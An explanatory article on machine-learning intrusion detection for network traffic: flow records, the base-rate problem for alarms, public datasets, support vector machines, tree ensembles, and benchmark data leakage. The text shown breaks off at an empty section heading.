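# Machine-learning classifiers for network intrusion detection across distributed nodes

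## Intrusion detection, network flows and the arithmetic of alarms

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a computer or network and raises an alarm when it finds signs of attack. A host-based system runs on one machine and reads its logs, processes and files. A network-based system reads the traffic passing through a router, a firewall or another point on the network. Some products can also cut the offending connection, and vendors call these intrusion prevention systems. The idea of automating detection goes back at least to 1980, when James P. Anderson proposed searching a computer's audit records (its log of who did what) for use at odd hours or in abnormal amounts.

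Much recent research replaces hand-written rules with a classifier, a program that learns from example traffic to label new traffic as normal or hostile. On a large network, no single machine receives all the traffic, so many machines share the job. Designers must decide which machines train the classifier, how to combine their models or classifications, and how much to trust each machine.

### Signatures and anomalies

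A signature is a pattern that matches a known threat. Scarfone and Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of malware that arrives as an attachment named "freepics.exe". A signature for that name catches every copy until the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe". Signature matching takes little computation, and an analyst can see at once which pattern set off the alarm, but it is weak against new attacks and variants of old ones. Signature tools such as Snort and Suricata are still common, as Campos (2026) notes in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*. NIST circulated a draft revision of its guide in 2012 but later retired the draft, so the 2007 edition remains current.

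Anomaly detection builds a profile of normal activity over a training period of days or weeks, then flags large departures from it. If web traffic normally takes up 13% of a network's bandwidth during working hours, a much higher share raises an alarm. This can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also flags rare but harmless activity. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a monthly maintenance job that moves large files, which will look like an attack if it did not run during the training period. If an attacker is already active during training, that activity becomes part of the profile. An attacker who increases malicious activity slowly enough can also cause a self-updating profile to include it as normal.

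Trained classifiers can work either way. One trained on labelled examples of harmless and hostile traffic depends, like a signature, on somebody having seen similar attacks before, though it may recognise variants that an exact pattern would miss. A classifier trained only on traffic presumed normal is an anomaly detector.

### From packets to flows to features

Computers exchange data in packets. Each packet has a header, with addresses and other delivery information, and usually a payload, which is the content. Recording and inspecting every packet on a fast link takes a lot of storage and processing, so most classifiers in this literature work on summaries of the traffic.

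*Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) is the Internet standard for exporting such summaries. It defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some time interval and share certain properties. These are traditionally the source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. (A port is a number that directs traffic to a particular program on a machine.) Together, these five properties identify only one direction of a conversation. The standard calls the summary of a flow a "flow record", but intrusion researchers usually call the summary itself a "flow" and often merge both directions into it.

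*Flow Monitoring Explained* (Hofstede, Čeleda and colleagues, 2014) describes how a device builds these records. The device keeps a table with one row per active flow. When a packet arrives, the device looks up the packet's five properties and adds to the matching row's packet and byte counts, or opens a new row if there is no match. A row expires when no packet has arrived for a set time, typically between 15 seconds and 5 minutes. Long-lived flows also produce a record at regular intervals, typically every 2 to 30 minutes, so that they are visible before they end. Many devices close a row early when they see a FIN or RST flag, which ends a connection under TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic.

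One sample record runs from port 9469 on a machine at 192.168.1.2 to port 80, the usual web port, on 192.168.1.254. It covers 17 packets and 3,329 bytes over 86.6 seconds. The duration is itself a feature, and simple division gives two more, a mean packet size of about 196 bytes and a rate of about 0.2 packets per second. The classifier receives only a list of such numbers. Typical lists also include the gaps between packets, counts for each direction and counts of TCP flags, and contain from about ten to more than a hundred features.

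Hofstede and colleagues put flow data at roughly 1/2000 of the original volume, so the 2.1 terabytes that crossed their university's link in a day would shrink to about a gigabyte. Flow data leaves out the content of the traffic, so a malicious attachment sent in an ordinary-looking connection may leave no trace in the features.

Flows also depend on choices built into the tool that produces them. In *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems*, Pinto, Vitorino and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the flows in two public datasets from the raw packets, using their own tool, and trained four kinds of tree-based classifier on the old and new versions. The classifiers consistently scored better on the new versions, but part of the gain may come from better labels, because the team also relabelled the flows using the datasets' documentation.

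The rule for ending a TCP flow shows how small these choices can be. CICFlowMeter, the tool behind several popular datasets, originally ended a flow at the first FIN. A later correction makes it wait until both sides have sent one, which is closer to the TCP specification. But *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) notes that commercial tools usually stop at the first FIN or RST, and that some records in the corrected datasets contain more than 100 of these flags. In this respect, the corrected datasets are less like the data a deployed detector would receive. Nodes that share a classifier therefore need the same flow-building rules and timeouts, or the same feature name will mean different things at different nodes.

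### Four outcomes

Suppose a network carries a million flows a day, 100 of them hostile, and runs a classifier that catches 95% of hostile flows and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Every flow falls into one of four cells:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile flow | true positive (TP): 95 | false negative (FN): 5 |
| Harmless flow | false positive (FP): 9,999 | true negative (TN): 989,901 |

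The standard measures are ratios of these cells:

- Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of hostile flows that raise an alarm. Other names are recall and true positive rate. Here it is 0.95.
- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless flows that raise an alarm, here 0.01.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that hostile traffic caused. Here it is 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%.
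- F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate), the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. It stays close to the smaller of the two, and here it is about 0.019.

Accuracy, the share of all flows labelled correctly, is 99.0% in this example, which is lower than the 99.99% that a program would score if it never raised an alarm.

### Why rare attacks swamp good detectors

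More than 99% of the alarms in this case are false, although both error rates look acceptable. The cause is the low base rate, the share of all flows that are hostile. Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, brought this argument to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and developed it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the common habit of judging a test by its error rates while forgetting how rare the condition is.

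The formula takes only a few steps. Let $N$ be the number of flows, $b$ the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. There are $bN$ hostile flows, which produce $dbN$ true alarms, and $(1-b)N$ harmless flows, which produce $f(1-b)N$ false ones. Precision is true alarms divided by all alarms, and $N$ cancels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability that an attack causes an alarm into the probability that an alarm means an attack. With $b = 0.0001$, $d = 0.95$ and $f = 0.01$, it gives the 0.9% above. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.001, raises precision only to about 8.7%, because there are still about 1,000 false alarms a day against the same 95 true ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

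Dividing true alarms by false ones makes it easier to see which error matters more:

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{d}{f}$$

Raising the detection rate from 0.95 to 1 improves this ratio by about 5%, while halving the false-alarm rate doubles it. When attacks are rare, nearly all the possible improvement in precision comes from reducing false alarms. The table holds the detection rate at 0.95 and varies the other two quantities.

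| Hostile share of flows | Precision at false-alarm rate 0.01 | at 0.001 | at 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 93% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.7% | 90% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 66% |

The last row uses Axelsson's base rate. He imagined a small installation with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even with perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, only about two-thirds of alarms would be genuine. With a detection rate of 0.7, 58% would be. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be genuine, and he expected the security officer to have stopped checking them.

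Axelsson's formula doesn't depend on his assumptions, but the inputs were guesses, and he called them subjective. He based his view of how many false alarms an operator would tolerate on studies of power stations, mills and ships, since nobody had run the experiment in computer security. He also pointed out that the result depends on the unit being counted. A flood or a port scan can produce thousands of hostile flows, and if software groups them into one alarm, the share of alarms that are real will be quite different from the per-flow precision. False alarms can also arrive in groups, so that share could be higher or lower than the per-flow figure, and only measurement in daily operation can establish the difference for a given network.

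Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a score becomes an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless flows. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which is standard in this literature, plots detection rate against false-alarm rate for every threshold. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only the far left of the curve, where false alarms are very rare, is of much use to an operator, and a curve can look excellent overall while being poor there.

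### The datasets behind the published figures

Nearly all published detection rates come from a handful of public datasets. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, surveyed 89 of them and found that most contain emulated traffic from a laboratory, partly because real captures expose addresses and content that organisations cannot share. Five names recur:

- KDD99 (1999) has 41 features per connection, which its makers extracted from a 1998 simulation of a US Air Force base network.
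- NSL-KDD (2009) is a smaller version without the duplicates, which Tavallaee, Lu and colleagues (2009) had found to make up about 78% of KDD99's training records and 75% of its test records.
- UNSW-NB15 (2015), from the University of New South Wales, has about 2.5 million flows with nine types of attack, all from a commercial traffic generator.
- CIC-IDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, covers five working days on a small test network, in about 2.8 million flows with roughly 80 features, and exists in both original and corrected versions.
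- CIC-IDS2018 repeats a similar scenario on hundreds of virtual machines in Amazon's cloud and has about 16 million flows.

Goldschmidt and Chudá advise against further use of the KDD family, which is more than 25 years old, though many recent studies still rely on it.

Attacks are far more common in these collections than in the worked example. Campos gives about seven harmless flows for each hostile one in UNSW-NB15. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) counts 1.43 million harmless flows in a cleaned CIC-IDS2017 and about 281,000 hostile ones across four attack families, so roughly one flow in six is hostile. The classifier from the worked example would reach 93% precision at UNSW-NB15's proportions (first row of the table), but only 0.9% on the network with 100 hostile flows in a million. Precision and F1 from a benchmark therefore do not carry over to a network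 with a different base rate. Detection and false-alarm rates do not depend on the base rate in this way, but they can change when the traffic itself is different.

### Many nodes instead of one

In a distributed detector, a node is a machine that observes traffic, trains a classifier, runs one, or does several of these. The simplest arrangement is centralised. Radack (2007), in *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, describes the usual commercial form, in which sensors monitor network segments, agents monitor individual hosts, and both send their findings to management servers, which analysts consult through a console. Because the findings are all in one place, an analyst can connect a probe at one office with a break-in at another.

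In a hierarchy, nodes report to a local head, perhaps one for each building or cluster of wireless devices. The head merges their reports and sends a summary upwards. This reduces traffic, and if a head fails, only its own branch drops out. In a peer-to-peer design, nodes exchange models or findings directly, without a centre. No single failure stops the system, but the number of messages grows quickly, since connecting each of 50 peers to all the others takes 1,225 links. There is also no central authority to check which nodes are taking part.

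The plainest reason for operators to distribute detection is coverage. A sensor at the border misses an attacker moving between two machines inside the network, and a scan spread thinly over many sites may not stand out at any one of them. Distributing detection also saves bandwidth, because a node that classifies its own flows needs to send only the results. Hofstede and colleagues note that the number of flow records rises sharply during a flood attack, and that the transport protocol most devices use to export them can lose many on the way to the collector.

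Privacy matters most when the nodes belong to different organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that will not share their traffic. A central system is also a single point of failure and an obvious target. Radack warns that intruders often attack detection systems to disable them or to read the configurations and known weaknesses stored there.

A system with several nodes can combine their classifiers or their decisions. In model aggregation, each node fits a classifier to its own traffic during training and sends its parameters, which the system merges into one classifier for all nodes. If two nodes give a feature the weights 0.2 and 0.6, a plain average gives it 0.4. In verdict fusion, several nodes judge the same event during detection, each with whatever classifier it has, and a rule such as majority vote turns their decisions into one. Fusion changes both the detection rate and the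 false-alarm rate.

Averaging model updates requires all nodes to use the same features and the same form of model, but the nodes do not have to observe the same attack. Fusion, which combines the nodes' verdicts, lets one node run a support vector machine and another a list of signatures, provided that both have evidence about the same event. A malicious node's false verdict in fusion affects the events on which it votes, whereas a corrupted update in averaging can alter the classifier that every other node uses.

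## How support vector machines and other classifiers label traffic

Model aggregation and verdict fusion both need a classifier that can label a single flow. The support vector machine (SVM) is a convenient first example because its simplest form can be worked by hand and the computation needed to run it is easy to count. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, introduced the version that can be trained on data no boundary can separate perfectly.

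### A linear SVM on two features

An SVM normally works on standardised features. For each feature, the training program subtracts the average over the training flows and divides by the standard deviation, so a value of 2 means two standard deviations above average. Without this step, byte counts in the thousands would outweigh durations of a few seconds. New flows need the same scaling as the training flows, according to *Support Vector Machines* in the manual for scikit-learn, a Python library. Nodes that share an SVM must therefore also share the averages and standard deviations.

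A linear SVM multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results together and adds a constant:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

A positive score means hostile and a negative score means harmless. Suppose the two features are duration and bytes sent, with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = -1$. A flow at $x = (2, 1)$ lasts much longer than average and sends somewhat more data. Its score is

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 - 1 = 1.0$$

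so it raises an alarm. An analyst can also see where the score came from: duration contributed 1.2 and bytes 0.8.

Flows that score exactly zero form the boundary, which is a straight line for two features and a flat surface, or hyperplane, for more. A flow's distance from the boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by the length of $w$. Here that length is $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64} = 1$, so the distance is also 1.0.

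Many lines might separate the hostile training flows from the harmless ones. An SVM uses the line with the widest margin, which is the empty strip between the two classes. By convention, the nearest hostile flows score +1 and the nearest harmless ones −1, which makes the margin $2/\lVert w \rVert$ wide. Suppose the nearest hostile flow is at (2, 1) and the nearest harmless one is at (0.8, −0.6). These two flows are exactly 2 apart and the margin is also 2 wide, so no other line could have a wider margin.

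The weights turn out to be a sum over training flows:

$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$$

Here $y_i$ is +1 for a hostile flow and −1 for a harmless one, and $\alpha_i$ is a number that training assigns to each flow. In the example, the two nearest flows each get 0.5, and $0.5 \times (2, 1) - 0.5 \times (0.8, -0.6)$ equals $(0.6, 0.8)$. Every flow further from the boundary gets zero. The flows with a non-zero $\alpha_i$ are the support vectors. They alone determine the boundary, so deleting all the other flows and training again would not change it.

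Cortes and Vapnik cite a result that when a boundary separates the training data without error, the expected error rate on new data is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. This ratio was as low as 0.03 on one of their real tasks. But the result assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data, which is a strong assumption for a network whose users and attackers change.

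### Overlapping traffic and the penalty C

Harmless and hostile flows usually overlap, so no line separates them completely. Finding the line with the fewest training errors is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in reasonable time. Cortes and Vapnik therefore penalised the size of each violation instead of counting errors. The usual penalty today is the hinge loss:

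$$\text{loss} = \max(0,\ 1 - y\,f(x))$$

A flow costs nothing if it is on the correct side and outside the margin. Otherwise the cost rises steadily with the distance it has strayed. These are the losses for four flows under the boundary above:

| Flow | True label | Score | Hinge loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | hostile | 1.0 | 0 | caught, at the edge of the margin |
| (1, 1) | hostile | 0.4 | 0.6 | caught, but inside the margin |
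| (0, 0.5) | hostile | −0.6 | 1.6 | missed |
| (1, 1) | harmless | 0.4 | 1.4 | false alarm |

Training finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max(0,\ 1 - y_i f(x_i))$$

The left-hand term is smaller when the margin is wider, and $C$ sets how heavily violations count. If the training set contains only the two nearest flows, (2, 1) and (0.8, −0.6), the original solution has no violations and an objective value of 0.5. Halving $w$ and $b$ leaves the boundary in place but doubles the margin, so each flow now has a loss of 0.5 and the objective value becomes $0.125 + C$. The original solution therefore has the lower value at $C = 1$ (0.5 against 1.125), while the wider margin gives the lower value at $C = 0.25$ (0.375 against 0.5).

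With thousands of flows, a wider margin makes more of them support vectors, and the boundary moves. A low $C$ limits the influence of any single flow, which helps when some labels are wrong. The scikit-learn manual describes $C = 1$ as a reasonable default and recommends a lower value for noisy data.

### Kernels and their running cost

With a flat boundary, increasing a feature's value can move the score in only one direction. If port scans produce flows with very few bytes, data theft produces flows with very many, and ordinary traffic lies in between, no single weight on the byte count can flag both extremes.

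One remedy is to add new features, such as squares and products of the old ones, and fit a flat boundary in the larger space. This boundary is curved in the original feature space. But the number of new features grows quickly. Cortes and Vapnik estimate that polynomials of degree 4 or 5 in 200 features may need a billion new ones.

A kernel is a function that gives the dot product of two flows in the larger space without computing their coordinates there. For two features, squaring the ordinary dot product gives the same result as expanding each flow to $(x_1^2, \sqrt{2}x_1x_2, x_2^2)$ and then taking the dot product. The support vectors (2, 1) and (0.8, −0.6) have a dot product of 1.0, and its square is also 1.0. Expanding them first gives $2.56 - 1.92 + 0.36$, which is 1.0 as well.

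The most common choice for intrusion data is probably the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$K(u, v) = \exp(-\gamma \lVert u - v \rVert^2)$$

It measures similarity, from 1 for identical flows down towards 0 for distant ones. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the two support vectors have a similarity of about 0.14. A larger $\gamma$ makes similarity fall off faster, so each training flow affects only its close neighbours. The score of a new flow is now a sum over support vectors:

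$$f(x) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b$$

A kernel SVM takes much more computation to run than a linear SVM. A linear SVM with 78 features, the number in CIC-IDS2017, needs 78 multiplications per flow. A kernel SVM with 5,000 support vectors compares the flow with each of them, which takes roughly 390,000 multiplications and 5,000 exponentials. At 10,000 flows a second, the linear SVM performs 780,000 multiplications a second and the kernel SVM 3.9 billion. The support vectors also take up about 3 megabytes, while the linear weights fit in under a kilobyte.

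A kernel SVM keeps some of its training flows as support vectors, so a node that shares its model also shares samples of its traffic. This matters when nodes belong to different organisations. Forero, Cano and Giannakis (2010) note in *Consensus-Based Distributed Support Vector Machines* that sensitive data may rule out such sharing.

### Why training slows down so quickly

Training a kernel SVM involves comparing training flows with one another. A full table of kernel values for $n$ flows has $n^2$ entries, which is 100 million for 10,000 flows and a trillion for a million. Practical programs keep only part of the table in memory and recompute the rest as needed.

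According to the scikit-learn manual, the training time of its kernel SVM solver grows between $n^2$ and $n^3$, where $n$ is the number of samples. If training on 10,000 flows took a minute, training on a million would take between a week and nearly two years. The library's separate solver for linear SVMs scales almost linearly to millions of samples.

Intrusion datasets are easily large enough to make SVM training time a problem. Alharbi and Ahmed (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning based Intrusion Detection in Realistic IoT Networks*, used about 35 million traffic records from 78 emulated Internet of Things (IoT) devices, such as building sensors and motor monitors. Their SVM ran for days without finishing, both on a local machine and on a paid cloud service, and they left it out of the comparison. They attribute the delay to a worst-case training time that grows as $n^3$,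 where $n$ is the number of records. That growth rate applies to kernel solvers, so the failure doesn't rule out a linear SVM on the same records.

The simplest way around the problem is to train on a sample. Cortes and Vapnik describe another way, which is to train on one portion of the data, keep only its support vectors, add the flows from the next portion that violate the current margin, and train again. Researchers have adapted this method to data held by many nodes, which pass support vectors to one another.

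### Training on normal traffic alone

The classifiers described so far need labelled attacks. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues, 2001) extended the SVM to unlabelled data. The resulting one-class SVM learns a region that contains most of the training flows and flags any flow outside it.

The method separates the training flows from the origin in the kernel's larger space. Under the RBF kernel every flow is at distance 1 from the origin, so all of them lie on the surface of a sphere, and a flat boundary cuts off a cap that contains the bulk of the traffic. In the original features, this cap becomes a closed region, or several, around the places where flows are dense. Writing $\phi(x)$ for the flow's position in the larger space, training minimises

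$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i \max(0,\ \rho - w \cdot \phi(x_i))$$

and a new flow raises an alarm when $w \cdot \phi(x)$ is below the threshold $\rho$.

The parameter $\nu$ (nu), between 0 and 1, replaces $C$. It is an upper bound on the share of training flows left outside the region and a lower bound on the share that become support vectors. Both bounds follow from the constraints that the values $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and that none exceeds $1/(\nu n)$. Every flow outside the region has this maximum value, so at most $\nu n$ flows can lie outside. Each support vector contributes at most $1/(\nu n)$ to the total, so there must be at least $\nu n$ support vectors.

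A one-class SVM trained on 100,000 flows with $\nu = 0.01$ leaves at most 1,000 of them outside its boundary and uses at least 1,000 as support vectors. If later harmless traffic looks just like the training traffic, about 1% of it will raise a false alarm, or some 10,000 alarms for every million flows. A smaller $\nu$ lowers this rate but enlarges the region in which an attack can go unnoticed. The bound applies only to the training flows, so a new application or a change in working hours can push the false-alarm rate well above $\nu$.

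scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection* distinguishes novelty detection, which assumes clean training data, from outlier detection, which assumes that the data already contain some anomalies. A one-class SVM trained on traffic presumed normal is doing novelty detection, and the presumption may be wrong. Suppose 3,000 of the 100,000 training flows are in fact hostile. With $\nu = 0.01$, at most 1,000 flows can be outside the region, so at least 2,000 hostile ones must be inside it or on its edge. Similar attacks will then pass as normal.

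Raising $\nu$ to 0.03 allows the method to exclude all 3,000 hostile flows, but doesn't ensure that those are the flows it excludes. A flood attack produces thousands of nearly identical flows, which form a dense cluster of the kind the method treats as normal. The method may instead exclude rare harmless flows.

### Rare attacks and class weights

An ordinary SVM adds up the hinge loss over all training flows, so a class with few flows has little influence on the total. Suppose 20 hostile flows and 200 harmless ones have such similar features that the SVM must give them all the same score. A score of −1 gives each hostile flow a loss of 2, for a total of 40, while a score of +1 gives each harmless flow a loss of 2, for a total of 400. Because training minimizes the loss, the SVM scores them all −1 and misses all 20 attacks.

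Jia, Jia and Qi (2004), in *Application of Weighted Support Vector Machines to Network Intrusion Detection*, found both in theory and in experiments that an SVM's error rates differ between classes when the classes differ in size. They also found the SVM too dependent on individual samples, including duplicates. A flow that appears 1,000 times in the training data counts 1,000 times in the sum of training errors that the SVM minimizes.

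Their remedy is to give each class its own weight, which multiplies $C$ for the flows in that class. If attack flows have a weight of 15 in the example, the penalty is 600 for missing them all and 400 for flagging everything, so the SVM now raises an alarm on all 220 flows. It catches the 20 attacks but also raises 200 false alarms. Changing a class weight shifts the boundary to trade missed attacks against false alarms, but it cannot separate flows that look alike.

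The common "balanced" setting gives each class a weight of $n/(2n_k)$, where $n$ is the total number of training flows and $n_k$ is the number in the class. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, used it on CICIoT2023, an IoT dataset in which attacks far outnumber harmless flows. Harmless flows got a weight of 9.42 and hostile flows 0.53. On an ordinary network, harmless flows outnumber attacks. If attacks made up 1 in 10,000 training flows, each hostile flow would count about 10,000 times as much as a harmless one.

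Balanced weights in effect train the classifier for a network where half of all traffic is hostile. At a realistic attack rate, this can produce far too many false alarms, so the operator has to choose smaller weights or raise the alarm threshold after training.

Another approach is to add artificial examples of the rare attacks. The standard method picks a rare flow and one of its neighbours from the same class, then creates a new flow at a random point between them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Effective Parallel SVM Intrusion Detection Model for Imbalanced Training Datasets*, tested a variant of this method on the NSL-KDD dataset and reported that accuracy rose from 98.1% to 98.9% while the false-alarm rate fell from 0.9% to 0.5%. But they appear to have added the artificial flows before splitting the data into training and test sets, so some test flows may be near-copies of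 training flows.

### Trees, forests and small neural networks

A decision tree classifies a flow through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single feature. *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) gives the example of a rule that combines a duration above 300 seconds with an average packet size below 800 bytes. Such rules suit flow data because attacks often show up as a combination of properties. Trees also do not need standardised features, since rescaling a feature rescales its threshold.

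A single tree can overfit to quirks of its training data, so most newer detectors combine many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the flows, considers a random subset of features at each test, and takes a vote among the trees. Boosting trains the trees in sequence, each one correcting the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost and LightGBM are two popular boosting programs.

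Tolay's experiment is one of the fuller comparisons. He first removed exact duplicates, which made up 55% of the records, so that no flow appeared in both the training and test data. His linear model was logistic regression, which draws the same kind of flat boundary as a linear SVM but replaces the SVM's hinge loss with a smoother penalty.

| Classifier | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Saved size | Training time | Time to classify 5,000 flows |
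|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 30.8% | 0.002 MB | 38 s | not reported |
| Decision tree | 97.2% | 0.97% | 0.5 MB | 14 s | 0.4 ms |
| Random forest | 96.9% | 0.23% | 22.5 MB | 99 s | 25 ms |
| XGBoost | 97.2% | 0.46% | 0.9 MB | 35 s | 4 ms |

The tree-based models were trained on 5 million flows and logistic regression on 14.4 million, so logistic regression's training time is not directly comparable with theirs. All the times come from a PC with 32 GB of memory, and small devices will be slower. Batching also affects speed. The forest took 14 milliseconds to classify a single flow, more than half the time it took to classify a batch of 5,000.

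XGBoost had the highest F1, but the forest would be the better choice at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 because its precision would be about 4%, compared with 2% for XGBoost, 1% for the single tree and less than 0.03% for logistic regression.

Tolay also shows how F1 can mislead when a test set consists mostly of attacks. Setting the logistic regression threshold to maximize F1 on validation data raised test F1 from 0.90 to 0.94, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 31% to 69%.

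Alharbi and Ahmed found a similar gap when they sorted their 35 million records into normal traffic and five kinds of attack. They report macro F1, which averages the F1 of each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones. A random forest scored 0.99, XGBoost 0.97, a neural network with three hidden layers 0.91 and logistic regression 0.72. Logistic regression had an overall accuracy of 99% but detected only 27% of brute-force records and 11% of malware-infection records. The random forest detected 94% and nearly 100% of them, so rarity alone cannot explain the failure. Logistic regression's linear boundary was probably also too simple.

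A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each layer. This extra arithmetic improves accuracy only on some tasks. *A Deployment-Aware Feasibility Framework for Machine Learning-Based IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that on small edge devices, a compact network reached 96.7% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for XGBoost and 94.1% for a random forest. But the network took 300 milliseconds to produce a result, while XGBoost took 22. In the study of I2P, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, the neural network reached 99.7% accuracy, lower than both random forest and XGBoost, and took longer to train and tune.

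Tree ensembles are usually fast enough on ordinary hardware. Tolay's XGBoost model has 300 trees, and a flow goes through at most eight tests in each, for a total of no more than 2,400 comparisons. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) timed random forest and LightGBM on a single processor core, and every configuration took less than 100 microseconds per flow, including feature preparation. Memory use depends mostly on the number and depth of the trees. The random forest in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Botnet Attack Detection in Edge-Computing Assisted IoT Networks* (2025) takes up 2.8 MB, an eighth the size of Tolay's, but it falsely flagged 4.1% of harmless traffic.

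Boosting can also be slow when poorly implemented. In *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026), XGBoost trained on NSL-KDD in 4 seconds and reached 80.5% accuracy, while an older form of gradient boosting took 48 seconds to reach 78.3%. Zhao and colleagues reported over 99% accuracy for an SVM on the same dataset, but the difference is probably due more to how the two teams tested than to the SVM itself.

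All these tree and neural-network models learned from labelled attacks. Labelling live traffic is expensive, and a model that scores well on a benchmark may still perform poorly on an unfamiliar network. Even the ranking of the two main tree ensembles changes between datasets. When Campos kept whole attack campaigns out of the training data, XGBoost had the higher F1 on CIC-IDS2017, while random forest did better on CIC-IDS2018.

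### Where SVMs still suit the task

Tree ensembles have become the usual choice when labelled flows are plentiful. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026), which describes an open-source detector for organisations with few resources, reports replacing a random forest with another tree ensemble, XGBoost, which takes about 2 microseconds per flow.

Direct comparisons with SVMs are now fairly scarce, and they generally favour tree-based classifiers. *A Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested three classifiers on harmless traffic and flood attacks from CIC-IDS2017. Random forest came first, followed by a decision tree and then a linear SVM, but all three did very well. Floods are easy to separate from normal traffic, so a linear SVM may be good enough for tasks like this.

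A result from outside network security gives some idea of how much a kernel can improve accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) classified measurements of computer hardware, with 166 features per sample. Logistic regression, which uses a flat boundary, reached 89.8% accuracy, an RBF-kernel SVM 96.2% and a random forest 98.2%. The kernel SVM therefore closed most of the gap between logistic regression and the forest. A kernel SVM is a reasonable alternative to trees when there are only a few thousand labelled flows, because training time hardly matters at that size.

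The one-class SVM has a clearer use because it needs no examples of attacks. It suits a node with steady traffic, such as a sensor that contacts the same two servers every day, if someone can vouch that the training period was free of attacks. False alarms will be harder to control on a busy office network, where new but harmless behaviour appears constantly.

Linear SVMs also have an advantage when many nodes must share one model. With 78 features, the whole classifier is 79 numbers, small enough for almost any device to store and send, and nodes can combine their models by averaging these numbers. Decision trees can't be averaged this way because two trees generally test different features in a different order. Nodes that use trees have to pool them into a larger forest or combine their predictions.

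## Accuracy on benchmarks, on unfamiliar networks and in daily operation

Most published scores for intrusion classifiers come from a single dataset. Researchers shuffle its flows, train on perhaps 70% of them and test on the rest. This works well when the flows are independent, but a single run of an attack can produce thousands of related flows within minutes, and shuffling spreads them across both the training and test sets. Scores usually fall, sometimes to the level of guessing, when the test data come from a separate run or a different network.

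### Near-identical flows on both sides of the split

Suppose an attacker's tool opens 1,000 connections to one web page, producing flows with almost the same duration, packet count and byte count. A random 70/30 split puts about 700 of them in the training set and 300 in the test set. A program that stores the training flows and gives each new flow the label of the most similar stored one will classify all 300 correctly, but it may still miss the same attack on a different page. Researchers call this problem data leakage, because the classifier received information about the test flows during training.

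A few near-copies of a test flow make it very likely that the training set contains at least one of them. If 70% of flows are randomly assigned to training and a test flow has nine near-copies in the dataset, the chance that none of them is in the training set is $0.3^9$, or about 1 in 50,000.

The public benchmarks are highly repetitive. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), counted about 159,000 port-scan flows in their corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from corrected data, which left only 7,695 port-scan flows. Removing exact duplicates only partly fixes the repetition, because two flows whose durations differ by a microsecond are both kept.

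Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, looked for the origin of such repetition in seven popular datasets. In CIC-IDS2017, all the denial-of-service attacks (attempts to overload a server) requested the Apache web server's default page. The server therefore sent back around 11,595 bytes in about 97% of the resulting flows, an amount found in no harmless flow.

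The team then tested whether a complex detector outperforms a simple one on such data. LUCID, a neural network for recognising flood attacks, uses 100 inputs per flow and reached an F1 of 0.997. A random forest with only three inputs (total TCP size, total packet size and duration) matched that score. Most of the remaining errors were failed connection attempts, and with those removed the forest made no errors. LUCID may well be better on varied traffic, but testing that would require a different dataset.

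### Holding out whole attack campaigns

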